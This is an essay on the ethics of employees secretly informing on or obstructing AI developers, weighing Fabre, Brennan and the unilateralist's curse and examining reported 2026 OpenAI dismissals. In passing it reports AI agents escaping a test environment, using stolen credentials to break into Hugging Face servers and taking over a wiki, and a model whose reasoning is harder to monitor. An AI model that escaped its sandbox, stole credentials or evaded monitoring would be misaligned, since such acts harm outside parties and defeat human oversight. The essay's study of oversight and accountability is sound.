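Many people already accept some concealment of purpose. In 1887 the reporter Nellie Bly pretended to be insane to write about a women's asylum in New York, and her articles helped secure better funding. In 1992 two ABC television producers used false work histories to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion, where they secretly filmed how staff handled old meat. Food Lion sued and, after an appeal, recovered two dollars. The American Society of Professional Journalists advises against undercover methods unless open ones will not yield information vital to the public, which is close to Fabre's condition of necessity.

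Union organisers sometimes take a job to organise the workplace, a practice called salting. Jaz Brisack went to work at a Starbucks café in Buffalo, New York, to do this, and the staff there voted to form a union in December 2021. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that organisers paid by a union can still be employees under federal labour law. The organiser conceals a motive but still does the job, and the plan succeeds only if most of the other workers vote for it.

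| Who | What they conceal | How they do the job | When the employer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover reporter | Profession and aim | Usually properly, for a few days or weeks | On publication |
| Union organiser | Aim in applying | Properly | When the campaign becomes public |
| Planted informant | Aim, and the people who receive the reports | Usually properly | Perhaps never |
| Employee who becomes an informant | A change of mind, then the reports | Usually properly | Perhaps never |

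These comparisons support a short deception that ends with publication. A reporter spends a few weeks inside, then publishes under their own name, with an editor who can be blamed for mistakes. The company can respond, and readers can judge whether the story justified the deception. None of these safeguards applies to a planted informant who stays at a developer for three years and reports to a private group.

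The organiser's case is a weaker precedent than it seems. Labour law gives workers a right to organise, and the employer has no legitimate interest in stopping them, so concealing the plan deprives the employer of little it was entitled to. But an AI developer has a legitimate interest in keeping its training methods from outsiders. The comparison would better fit an engineer who joined a developer to persuade colleagues to demand stronger safety rules, because that engineer would conceal a purpose but still do the job and keep the company's secrets.

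### The planted insider and the employee who changes their mind

A planted insider seems to wrong the employer more than an employee who later becomes an informant. The employer hired the planted insider only because it did not know what they wanted. An employee who joined in good faith made an honest promise and discovered the wrongdoing by doing the job. That employee also has the evidence that Fabre requires, whereas the planted insider took the job to look for it.

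In a 2026 online discussion about OpenAI, one participant said they had considered joining the company with the intention of doing a bad job, but had found the question close and decided against it. They said they would have needed far stronger reasons to turn against an employer they had joined honestly, because they would then be exploiting trust they had earned. Everyone who dealt with them afterwards would have to wonder whether they might do it again, even after years of good conduct. They also thought that someone who plays a part from the start can keep track of what is false, while someone who changes sides halfway may become unsure of their own sincerity.

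This argument explains why a friend's betrayal hurts more than a stranger's, but it doesn't show that the planted insider does less wrong. A planted insider also makes friends at work and wins their trust, while knowing they will betray it. The argument is better as a warning to employees who change their minds after joining. The longer they accept new confidences while secretly passing them on, the more their deception resembles a planted insider's and the less their honest start matters. An engineer who joined in good faith and makes one confidential report to a regulator has deceived their colleagues only a little.

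Likewise, only an employee who changed their mind can use the excuse that the company misled its recruits about safety. A planted insider never believed the company's claims, so they cannot say they were misled.

### Brennan on defending others against officials

Fabre's book sets sabotage aside, so people who want to defend obstruction usually turn to Jason Brennan's *When All Else Fails* (2018). A description of the book by GISME, a Georgetown University institute, presents resistance to a government's wrongdoing as another option alongside Hirschman's exit and voice.

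Brennan starts from the ordinary right to defend other people. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he describes this as a right to use violence or deceit against an aggressor when we reasonably believe that someone is in imminent danger of serious harm or a serious violation of their rights. Most people think that officials of a democratic government are largely exempt, which Brennan calls the special immunity thesis. He rejects every argument he examines for it and concludes that we may defend people against officials whenever we could defend them against a private person doing the same thing. He calls this moral parity, and it holds even for an official who promised to follow orders in return for pay.

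The most important argument for immunity is that governments have authority. Brennan (2019), in *Simone Sepe on When All Else Fails*, replies that a government may have the authority to set speed limits and collect taxes without having any authority to commit a grave injustice. In the 1850s, American law required officers to return people who had escaped from slavery. Brennan thinks it absurd that bystanders had a duty to let them do it, even if the government was legitimate overall. A review in Reason quotes him as saying that people may also join a government bureaucracy "in order to sabotage some of its operations from within".

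The argument doesn't need Brennan's most disputed step when it is applied to a company, because nobody thinks that managers have a democratic government's immunity. The engineer agreed to let managers assign work and set deadlines, but that agreement didn't give managers the authority to endanger strangers. If the engineer may lie to stop a burglar from hurting someone, they may also lie to stop an executive from doing so.

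But the ordinary right of defence applies only when the danger is imminent and the harm serious, and defence must aim to stop a particular wrong. Brennan says that someone who beats up a bully a year after the bullying is taking revenge, not acting in self-defence. He also says he is offering no theory of social change, and that deceit and violence work better for stopping an immediate injustice than for changing policy. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *When All Else Fails*, he takes no position on whether such actions are often justified in practice, which depends on whether they would work and what else one could do.

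Within these limits, Brennan's argument could cover an extreme case at an AI company. Suppose a manager is about to send a terrorist group instructions for making a pathogen, and an employee lies to delay the message until the police arrive. Few people would blame the employee. An employee who slows a research programme for two years because advanced AI might one day kill everyone is in a very different position. The danger may be real, but this employee is trying to change the company's policy, and Brennan does not claim to have defended that. His book also defends violence against officials in some cases, but a dispute over whether to release a model is no reason for violence.

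### The appeal to stop doing good work

The 2026 discussion about OpenAI began with a post by an engineer who wanted the company's employees to obstruct it. OpenAI had just agreed to work with the US military, and the engineer believed it had accepted uses that Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. Others were telling OpenAI's staff that they had a duty to resign. The engineer thought this went too far, and said that the staff only had a duty to stop doing good work and could easily find other jobs if the company eventually dismissed them.

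One reader objected that resigning is far easier to justify than staying to undermine the company. The reader argued that every contract includes an unwritten promise that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other, and that colleagues rely on this promise every day. The engineer answered that harming OpenAI was not the same as harming people, and that everyone, including the company's staff, would benefit if it slowed down. The reader called this self-deception, saying that secretly harming people for their own good is dishonest.

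Other participants sought a middle position. One argued that employees sell their work without promising to share the chief executive's aims, and that most people do not devote themselves to maximising their employer's profits. On this view, employees may do no more than the job requires, especially if the employer is behaving badly. This is persuasive as long as the employee is open about it. An engineer who declines extra work and says why is practising internal dissent, but one who pretends to have done the work is obstructing, and may leave a fault in something other people depend on for their safety.

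The best argument for the post was that OpenAI's leaders had broken their word first. People had joined an organisation that promised to benefit humanity, and it had become something else. The reader who had objected to the post accepted this point, and said that anyone calling for sabotage should present such evidence instead of assuming that everyone already disliked the company. The argument weakens OpenAI's claim to its employees' loyalty, but it doesn't justify deceiving colleagues, many of whom joined because of the same promise.

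Participants also disagreed about whether obstruction would help. One feared that it would only put Google DeepMind or xAI in the lead, and that damaging AI safety research would be worst of all. Another replied that smaller developers depend on the leaders' progress, so weakening any leader would delay dangerous AI and reduce the pressure on the rest. Neither had much evidence, and an employee deciding whether to obstruct would have little more. Another objection was that only some employees would follow the advice, so the work would continue at nearly the same speed but less safely.

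The engineer stood by the main point but admitted writing the post quickly, and asked whether to replace it with a better version.

### What deceit does to colleagues and to trust

Covert work harms people who have done nothing wrong. Dudai quotes a former member of the Irish Republican Army who remembered staying in informers' homes and perhaps going on holiday with them. He said the sense of personal betrayal "keeps the wound open". Fabre thinks that betraying comrades does not wrong them if they share responsibility for an injustice serious enough to justify the betrayal. This is a good defence of someone who informs on managers who hid a test, but it does not apply to betraying a colleague who ran the test honestly and argued for publishing it. Obstruction can harm such a colleague more directly, because they may get the blame for a failure that somebody else caused.

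Defenders can reply that strangers whose lives are at risk have a stronger claim than colleagues who would feel betrayed. They are right if secrecy is the only way to save those lives. A grave enough danger can therefore outweigh the betrayal, but defenders still have to show how grave the danger is.

Deceit can also change the deceiver. The Notre Dame review quotes Fabre's admission that years of lying and manipulation "may have deeply corrupting effects on those agents themselves". It adds that the corruption spreads more easily within groups bound together by secrecy. A covert informant in contact with only a few trusted outsiders will hear little criticism and may find each lie easier than the last.

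Connor Leahy and a co-author named Gabe criticise people in AI safety who think that AGI development should stop but hide this view to keep their influence. They call this lying, and argue that it makes lying more acceptable to everyone around them. A critic replied that most people would not call silence a lie, and that someone can honestly support a second-best policy because the best one has no chance. That is a fair defence of tact, but it doesn't justify a covert informant's conduct, because the informant has to actively mislead colleagues whenever they ask about a leak.

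A more general worry is that honest people become harder to believe when everyone knows that lying is sometimes permitted. In a review of Brennan's *When All Else Fails*, the law professor Simone Sepe uses game theory to argue that if everyone knew politicians could rightly lie for a good cause, voters would stop believing anything they said. The same could happen to safety researchers. If many of them believed that they could deceive an employer to stop a dangerous release, a manager or regulator who heard that a model had escaped its sandbox would have to ask whether it really had. Honest whistleblowers would be harmed most, because their warnings depend on others taking their word for what they saw. In his published reply to Sepe, Brennan discusses authority and does not answer this objection.

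A defender could say that the permission to deceive is narrow. We still trust a friend who we know would lie to a murderer about where the victim was hiding, because we do not expect to be in the murderer's place. That argument works for a single lie in an emergency, but it is less reassuring about someone who would hide their real purpose for years, based on a private judgement about which companies are dangerous enough.

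### Who can hold a covert actor to account

An open whistleblower can be questioned and can lose the argument. Secrecy is attractive largely because it avoids this. Sepe objects that Brennan would turn ordinary citizens into "unaccountable arbiters of justice". Brennan could reply that the decision would otherwise be left to other unaccountable people. This reply is somewhat persuasive in the case of an AI company, whose executives decide in private how much danger the public should face.

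The reply works for informing but not for obstruction. An informant who goes to a regulator makes the company more accountable, because officials can then check the claim. Someone who secretly obstructs a project adds a second hidden decision to the company's. The public still doesn't know about the danger, and the company doesn't know why its project is failing. Fabre's requirement of accountability afterwards suggests that the obstructer could partly remedy this by revealing what they did as soon as the emergency is over. Anyone who would never be willing to reveal it probably doubts that others would approve.

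People with opposite aims can claim the same justification. An employee who thinks AI will soon cure cancer might believe safety tests cause avoidable deaths and try to undermine the tests. A patriot might secretly help one country's developers against another's. Some scientists who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union also believed they were making the world safer. Sepe adds that people with selfish motives will imitate those with good ones, so a company that tolerated principled spies would have trouble recognising selfish ones. He also imagines a bystander who attacks an officer to stop an injustice, and a second who attacks the first for the same reason. Similarly, at an AI developer, one employee might secretly delay a release while another secretly removes a safeguard to speed it up.

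The best reply to the worry about abuse is that people also abuse the right of self-defence, which nobody would abolish for that reason. Only people who are right about the danger have the permission, so a sincere mistake does not justify sabotaging a safety test. But a court can usually examine a claim of self-defence. If a covert act stays secret, nobody can separate sound claims from mistaken ones, and each side will keep believing that its own are sound.

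### Why not resign?

An engineer at a frontier developer can usually leave and find other well-paid work, whereas most of the people in Brennan's examples cannot avoid the officials who threaten them or someone nearby. Someone who could easily leave, but would have to deceive everyone at work by staying, needs a good reason to stay.

The usual argument against resigning is that it does nothing for the people in danger. The company will hire a replacement, who may care less, and the engineer will no longer see what happens inside. Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress but gave it no test results to examine. This is a serious argument for staying on as an informant, since an informant who leaves cannot supply new evidence.

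It gives much less support to obstruction, because the choice is seldom between resigning quietly and staying to obstruct. The engineer can refuse to work on the release, tell the board why, report the danger to a regulator and then resign. Someone who prefers obstruction has to show that it would achieve something that all of these steps together would not. Usually it could add only a delay, and the company can make up the lost time once it finds the cause or replaces the person responsible.

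### What a defender must show, and the omitted test

Fabre and Brennan start from different problems but set similar conditions for justifying covert work. A defender of such work must show sufficient **cause**, meaning specific evidence of a grave threat to other people for which the company has no good excuse. The defender must also show **necessity**, meaning that open methods, including a report to an authority, have failed or would clearly fail. The work must be **proportionate**, doing much less harm than it prevents, counting the harm to colleagues and to trust in other safety researchers. It must also have a reasonable **prospect of success**, so somebody must be able to use the information, or the delay, to avert the danger.

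In the invented case, the engineer does not know why the safety report omits the sandbox test, so they cannot yet show a cause. Secrecy is not yet necessary either, because they have not asked the report's editors. If they ask and learn that the managers hid a sound test of a dangerous model, the cause becomes much stronger, but the next step would still be to go to the board or a regulator. One confidential report to an official who can demand the test records is ordinary whistleblowing, and would probably make further spying unnecessary.

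Continued informing becomes defensible if the regulator believes the engineer's report but has no power to obtain the records, and the company is preparing another false report about a more dangerous model. The engineer could then stay and tell the regulator what each new company report leaves out. This would be proportionate if the engineer passed on only the results the company was hiding, and it would have a prospect of success if officials could use them to warn the public or stop a release. It should end when the regulator can get the information openly. Passing the same material to a private group would be harder to defend, since the group has less power to act and is accountable to nobody for its mistakes.

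A planted insider could hardly meet these conditions, because they would not have known about the sandbox test before applying for the job. If an earlier informant had told them about it, that informant could have gone to the regulator directly. Planting someone is easiest to justify when a developer has already deceived the public, has silenced its own staff and is beyond the reach of any regulator. Even then, the insider should look for evidence of that deception, tell people who can act on it, and expect to explain themselves publicly afterwards.

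Only an emergency could justify obstruction. Suppose the company will publish the model's weights tonight, the engineer has strong evidence that the model could help its users kill large numbers of people, and neither the board nor the regulator has answered. A delay until morning might let one of them intervene. But if the release depends on the engineer's work, the engineer can get that delay by openly refusing to do it, which also alerts the company to the problem. Secret obstruction would help only if the release could go ahead without the engineer and nobody would listen to the refusal. The engineer would then be interfering with other people's work on a dangerous system, where a mistake could disable a safeguard. They would also be relying on their own reading of a test that their colleagues may have had good reason to drop.

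## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three deny it. By the end of the month, OpenAI had not said publicly what they had allegedly disclosed or to whom. Any moral judgement of the case depends on which account is true.

### The events before the dismissals

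In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records for six days, which critics thought too short, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

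OpenAI cited their review on 31 August when answering questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, according to a letter from his office. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the audit.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during this review, and Balesni also worked on the incident. Both studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which was popularized by the summer's petition for slower AI development. The petition's signatories included 394 OpenAI employees.

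On 1 September The Information reported that a new OpenAI model, Astra, used a technique that made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's later reporting on the search. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs.

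Greenblatt worked at Redwood at the time, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). That makes the chats hard to interpret, because OpenAI had invited Redwood to look at its records. One would expect somebody passing on secrets to use disappearing messages, but many people who work in security use them routinely. Their deletion also destroys evidence that could have cleared an innocent sender.

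### What OpenAI alleges

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on the day The Wall Street Journal reported them. It said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers went outside established procedures, and it alleged a pattern of misconduct in how they handled confidential research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, noted that the company did not name the researchers or any outside organisation, or say what kind of information was involved.

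The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, the material may have included trade secrets, but "architecture" could mean anything from a detailed design to the mere existence of a new one.

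OpenAI's later comments left unclear whether its complaint included the researchers' contact with evaluators. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said that it had found a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) carried a statement that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

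### What the researchers answer

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny that they were The Information's source and say the article damaged their work, which was to get several companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

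Each of them also described the reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal:

- Korbak wrote that the company told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out during the investigation.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies this. His work on the agreement between companies required a lot of contact with outsiders, and he says he did it in discussion with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
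- Wang wrote that the reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

These accounts are more specific than anything OpenAI has published, and some could be checked. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and Balesni's managers would know what they approved. But the researchers chose which allegations to answer. The letter does not mention Greenblatt or the Signal chats, which became public later. Balesni says he did send documents to outsiders, so the dispute in his case is over whether he had permission and whether he removed enough from them.

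The letter ends by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly to the rest of the field. The third recommendation includes stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### OpenAI's reply and the questions from Congress

OpenAI said in a statement the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

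The two sides therefore agree, at least on paper, about what OpenAI should do, but they disagree about what its rules were in September. OpenAI calls them clear, while the researchers say the company was writing them as it went along. Both could be partly right. The general ban on sharing confidential information was presumably clear to everyone, but it gives little guidance to someone whose job is to explain confidential records to an evaluator.

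Casar called the dismissals outrageous as soon as they became public. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The same letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the report is true, this is a serious case of internal dissent failing, but it does not show why OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni.

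The 20 Democrats were in the House minority and could not force OpenAI to answer. California's attorney general has more power, and in the week of the dismissals he sent the company an investigative subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents, though the dismissals were not its stated subject.

### Neither a leak nor a whistle

Casar's letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and OpenAI's first statement made them sound like leakers. The researchers accept neither description. They do not claim to have exposed anything, and they say their contacts were authorized. They say they were doing assigned work with people their employer had invited in or knew about.

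Calling the dismissed employees whistleblowers may therefore not help them, because it implies that they told outsiders something OpenAI wanted to hide, which they deny. It also makes the case sound more heroic than their letter does. Their complaint is closer to that of an employee who follows the usual practice at work and then finds that the company has a stricter rule.

Staff who deal with evaluators are unusually exposed to this problem. An evaluator needs to know which records exist, what the technical terms mean and which results surprised the staff. A contact who answers only what the written agreement covers will leave the evaluator with a poor understanding of the incident, but one who answers helpfully will sometimes say more than a company lawyer would want. Korbak and colleagues write that close communication was essential to building trust with the investigators. It probably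 was, but after weeks of friendly work an employee can easily mistake that trust for permission from the company.

### Whether the law should protect talking to a safety group

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, doubted that the law would protect the three researchers if they had shared what the press reports alleged. In a post that Nolan quotes, Bullock wrote that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He also thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, and said he would wait for the facts.

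There are good reasons for his view. An employee can pick a private group because it already agrees with them, and the group may have no duty to keep the material safe. If the law protected every such disclosure, a company could not dismiss someone for giving its model designs to a group that merely called itself a safety organisation.

Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) made the contrary case in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The three, who between them have worked inside a frontier developer and supported AI whistleblowers, pointed to the order of events. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it a great idea to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. About two weeks later, Greg Brockman signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after that, OpenAI dismissed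 three people, reportedly for sharing information with evaluators.

They also argued that OpenAI's record gives the public little reason to take its word. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and outside investigators, not OpenAI, revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki. They wrote that under voluntary self-policing, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest.

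The wiki episode is the best answer to Bullock because it shows that private investigators sometimes find what officials have missed. The order of events is weaker evidence. A company that promises evaluators access has not promised to let each employee decide what the evaluators see, just as a firm that hires an auditor does not let every clerk hand over the files. The argument that OpenAI punished people for talking to evaluators also assumes an explanation for the dismissals that OpenAI disputes.

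A law could distinguish between private recipients. An evaluator that already has the company's permission and has agreed to confidentiality poses much less risk than a campaign group or a personal friend. Protecting honest answers to such an evaluator's questions would address most of Bullock's likely concerns and give some security to a future employee in Korbak's position. This protection would not cover messages about model designs sent to someone outside the evaluation.

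### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner agreed that he had shared a document but disputed that it was a leak. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he described it as a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI. He said he had removed sensitive material and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which was normal at OpenAI at the time. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

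Aschenbrenner thought the real reasons for his dismissal were a memo he had written criticising OpenAI's security and his refusal to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. Mowshowitz, who summarised the interview in *OpenAI #8*, warned that it gave only one side, but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

In both cases, safety researchers said that they had followed the custom of the time and removed sensitive details, and that OpenAI was using confidentiality as a pretext. The repetition makes their account of the custom more believable. But the earlier case counts slightly against the researchers dismissed in 2026, because by then everybody at OpenAI could have known that the company had dismissed a colleague for sharing a document with outsiders. Anyone working with outsiders after that had good reason to get permission in writing.

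Aschenbrenner's case also shows how a real breach can be a pretext for dismissal. If he broke a rule that most of his colleagues also broke, and OpenAI enforced it only against him because of his memo, the dismissal would be unfair even though the rule was real. To test for this in the 2026 dismissals, one could check whether employees who had shared similar material for reasons unrelated to safety kept their jobs.

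### How the four views judge each version

The table leaves out Wang's email access, which raises separate questions. It takes three versions of what the researchers might have told outsiders.

| What happened | Dissent stays inside | Serious wrongdoing may go outside | Dangers may go outside even if legal | Covert work can be justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They shared only what their jobs allowed | No broken promise | Nothing to justify | Nothing to justify | Nothing to justify |
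| They revealed a danger without permission, but no technical detail | Wrong; they should have argued inside or resigned | Right if the wrong or danger was serious and internal channels had failed | Right if the danger was grave, their evidence was good and OpenAI had no adequate process for hearing them | Right, even in secret, if open methods had failed or clearly would |
| They gave away model designs without permission | Wrong | Wrong, since a warning did not need the designs | Wrong, for the same reason | Almost certainly wrong, as the designs could help others build such models |

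If the researchers' account is accurate, even someone who thinks employees must never break a confidence should object to the dismissals. Most defenders of covert work should not defend the researchers if they gave away designs. The four views disagree only about a possibility between these two, that one of the researchers told Greenblatt that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor but did not explain how OpenAI had built it.

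The three would have trouble defending that disclosure. Their own letter says that, until October, OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Balesni was discussing monitoring with board members and top executives. With that much access, they would find it hard to show that internal channels had failed, and harder still to show that they needed secrecy. The warning might also have had little benefit beyond giving outsiders earlier notice, since OpenAI's own published document on GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor.

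Whether dismissal was a fair penalty is a separate question. An employee who misjudged an unclear rule once would usually get a warning. OpenAI alleges several violations by each of the three, and dismissal would be easier to defend if the company could show that they understood the rule and kept breaking it.

Whether Wang acted wrongly depends on her intention. She would not deserve condemnation under any of the four views if she opened a message by accident and reported it. If she had searched the executive's inbox for evidence of wrongdoing, she would have needed the kind of justification that Fabre requires of a spy, including specific grounds for suspicion beforehand. OpenAI has not publicly accused her of such a search.

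### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Clear rules of the kind the dismissed researchers asked for would have prevented most of this dispute. Useful rules would specify which subjects staff may discuss freely with an evaluator, which need approval and from whom, and which are off limits. They would also name the channels to use and be dated, so that nobody could judge a conversation by rules introduced a month later.

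During an emergency such as the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators will ask about things the rules don't cover. One manager could have the authority to answer such requests in writing within hours. With such a record, Korbak could show the Safety and Security Committee any message approving what he told METR, and OpenAI could show any refusal he had ignored.

Keeping records makes people speak less frankly when they know that security staff may read what they write. A company could also use strict rules to hide embarrassing facts, by putting every failed test on the forbidden list. The evaluator should therefore see the rules before agreeing to the work and publish them with its findings, so that readers can tell whether it found no problem or wasn't allowed to ask.

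### Confidential interviews in place of secret informing

Written rules protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions, but they don't help the evaluator learn what to ask. Some proposals for verifying international agreements on AI would let inspectors interview a developer's employees in confidence. The same method could work at a single company. Developers can accept staff interviews without a treaty, as Anthropic did for METR's October assessment.

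The interviews could replace secret informing only if the evaluator chose whom to speak to and no manager or company lawyer was in the room. The company would promise beforehand not to punish anyone for an honest answer, and the evaluator would promise to keep technical details secret. The evaluator could select people at random and ask everyone the same questions, such as whether they know of a test result that the company's safety report leaves out. It would then be hard to tell which employees had revealed something.

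This would suit the engineer with the missing sandbox test. They could answer truthfully without choosing an outside contact, copying a file or deceiving colleagues, who would all know about the interviews. The evaluator could then ask the report's editors to explain, and might discover within a day that the test was faulty. A covert informant can give outsiders the same fact, but they cannot easily check it without exposing the informant.

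But people have to trust the promise of protection. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private. Two months later the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that all eleven people his team had approached in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. An AI researcher has far less to fear than an Iraqi scientist did, but might still refuse a private interview after watching a guard escort METR's main contact out of the building.

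When the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also end the interviews if they become uncomfortable, or redact parts of the results, as Anthropic did with METR's. Random selection can't keep interviewees anonymous on a team of four people. A law could fix some of this by requiring access and forbidding retaliation over interview answers. Without one, a developer could at least agree to let the evaluator say publicly if the company cuts its access short or refuses it an interview.

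## Whether one employee's judgement is reliable enough

An employee who cannot speak to an evaluator in confidence has to decide alone whether to tell anyone outside the company. Three of the four views allow disclosure in some cases, and all three face the objection that the employee may be wrong. The engineer may have misread the sandbox logs, or may not have heard that a colleague found a bug in the test. Careful employees make such mistakes less often, but the more people who could disclose something, the more likely it is that one of them will do so because of a mistake.

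### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take some step without the others' agreement. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it, but the most optimistic person can go ahead alone. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, even if nobody is selfish and the group's average estimate is right.

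One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but didn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that disclosing some piece of information would be wrong, and that each of *n* employees has a probability *p* of mistakenly deciding to disclose it. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one discloses is:

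1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 employees each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. With ten employees, it is about 40%.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often employees of AI companies misjudge such a question. Far fewer than 100 people may know about the engineer's missing test. If six do, the chance is 26%. Many people who think a disclosure is justified also never make it. If only one in fifty of the employees who wrongly favoured disclosure actually disclosed, the chance for 100 employees would fall to about 10%.

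### Shared evidence, consultation and checking

The 99% figure also assumes that employees make mistakes independently, consult nobody and tell someone who acts on their claim without checking it. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately, keeping 100 employees and a 5% error rate.

| What changes | Chance of a harmful disclosure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| The employees form ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group makes the same judgement | 40% |
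| All 100 make the same judgement | 5% |
| Each first needs the agreement of a colleague who judges independently and is wrong 5% of the time | 22% |
| Each first asks a sympathetic friend, who agrees with half of all mistaken plans | 92% |
| A regulator investigates before acting, and recognises a false alarm 90% of the time | 10% |

Employees of one company often share mistakes, because they read the same test logs and hear the same rumours. Shared mistakes make a wrongful disclosure less likely but harder to catch. If a faulty log misleads all 100 employees, a reporter who rings three of them will hear the same story three times and may think it confirmed. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree. A reader of the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* noted that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock becomes more confident when forecasters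 who don't normally think alike reach the same answer.

Consulting someone helps a great deal if that person is willing to say no. In the table, consulting a sympathetic friend lowers the chance only from 99% to 92%, and the reduction would be even smaller if the engineer showed the friend only the worrying runs.

A recipient who checks the claim can prevent most of the harm from an employee's mistaken judgement. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Likewise, an engineer who reports confidentially to a regulator needs only enough evidence to justify an investigation.

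But Armstrong thought that such protection was weakest for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fell into all three categories. A regulator who cannot obtain or understand the test records will catch far fewer than 90% of false alarms, and a reporter has no power to demand the records.

### What other people's silence means

The formula describes people who act on their own impression without asking why nobody else has. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that sensible people would ask. The engineer's decision makes a difference only if everyone else keeps quiet. If the others all know about the test and are as sensible as the engineer, their silence suggests they saw a good reason for leaving it out, so the engineer should be less sure.

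However, if everybody reasoned this way, they would all stay silent whatever they thought, and their silence would no longer be evidence of anything. The post's mathematical solution is for people who favour disclosure to go ahead only some of the time. If 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a disclosure would be good, and it is equally likely to be good or bad, anyone who favours it should go ahead with a probability of about 15%. The table compares the results with those of two simpler rules.

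| How the 15 people decide | Chance that a bad disclosure happens | Chance that a good disclosure doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost zero |
| Each who favours disclosure goes ahead 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

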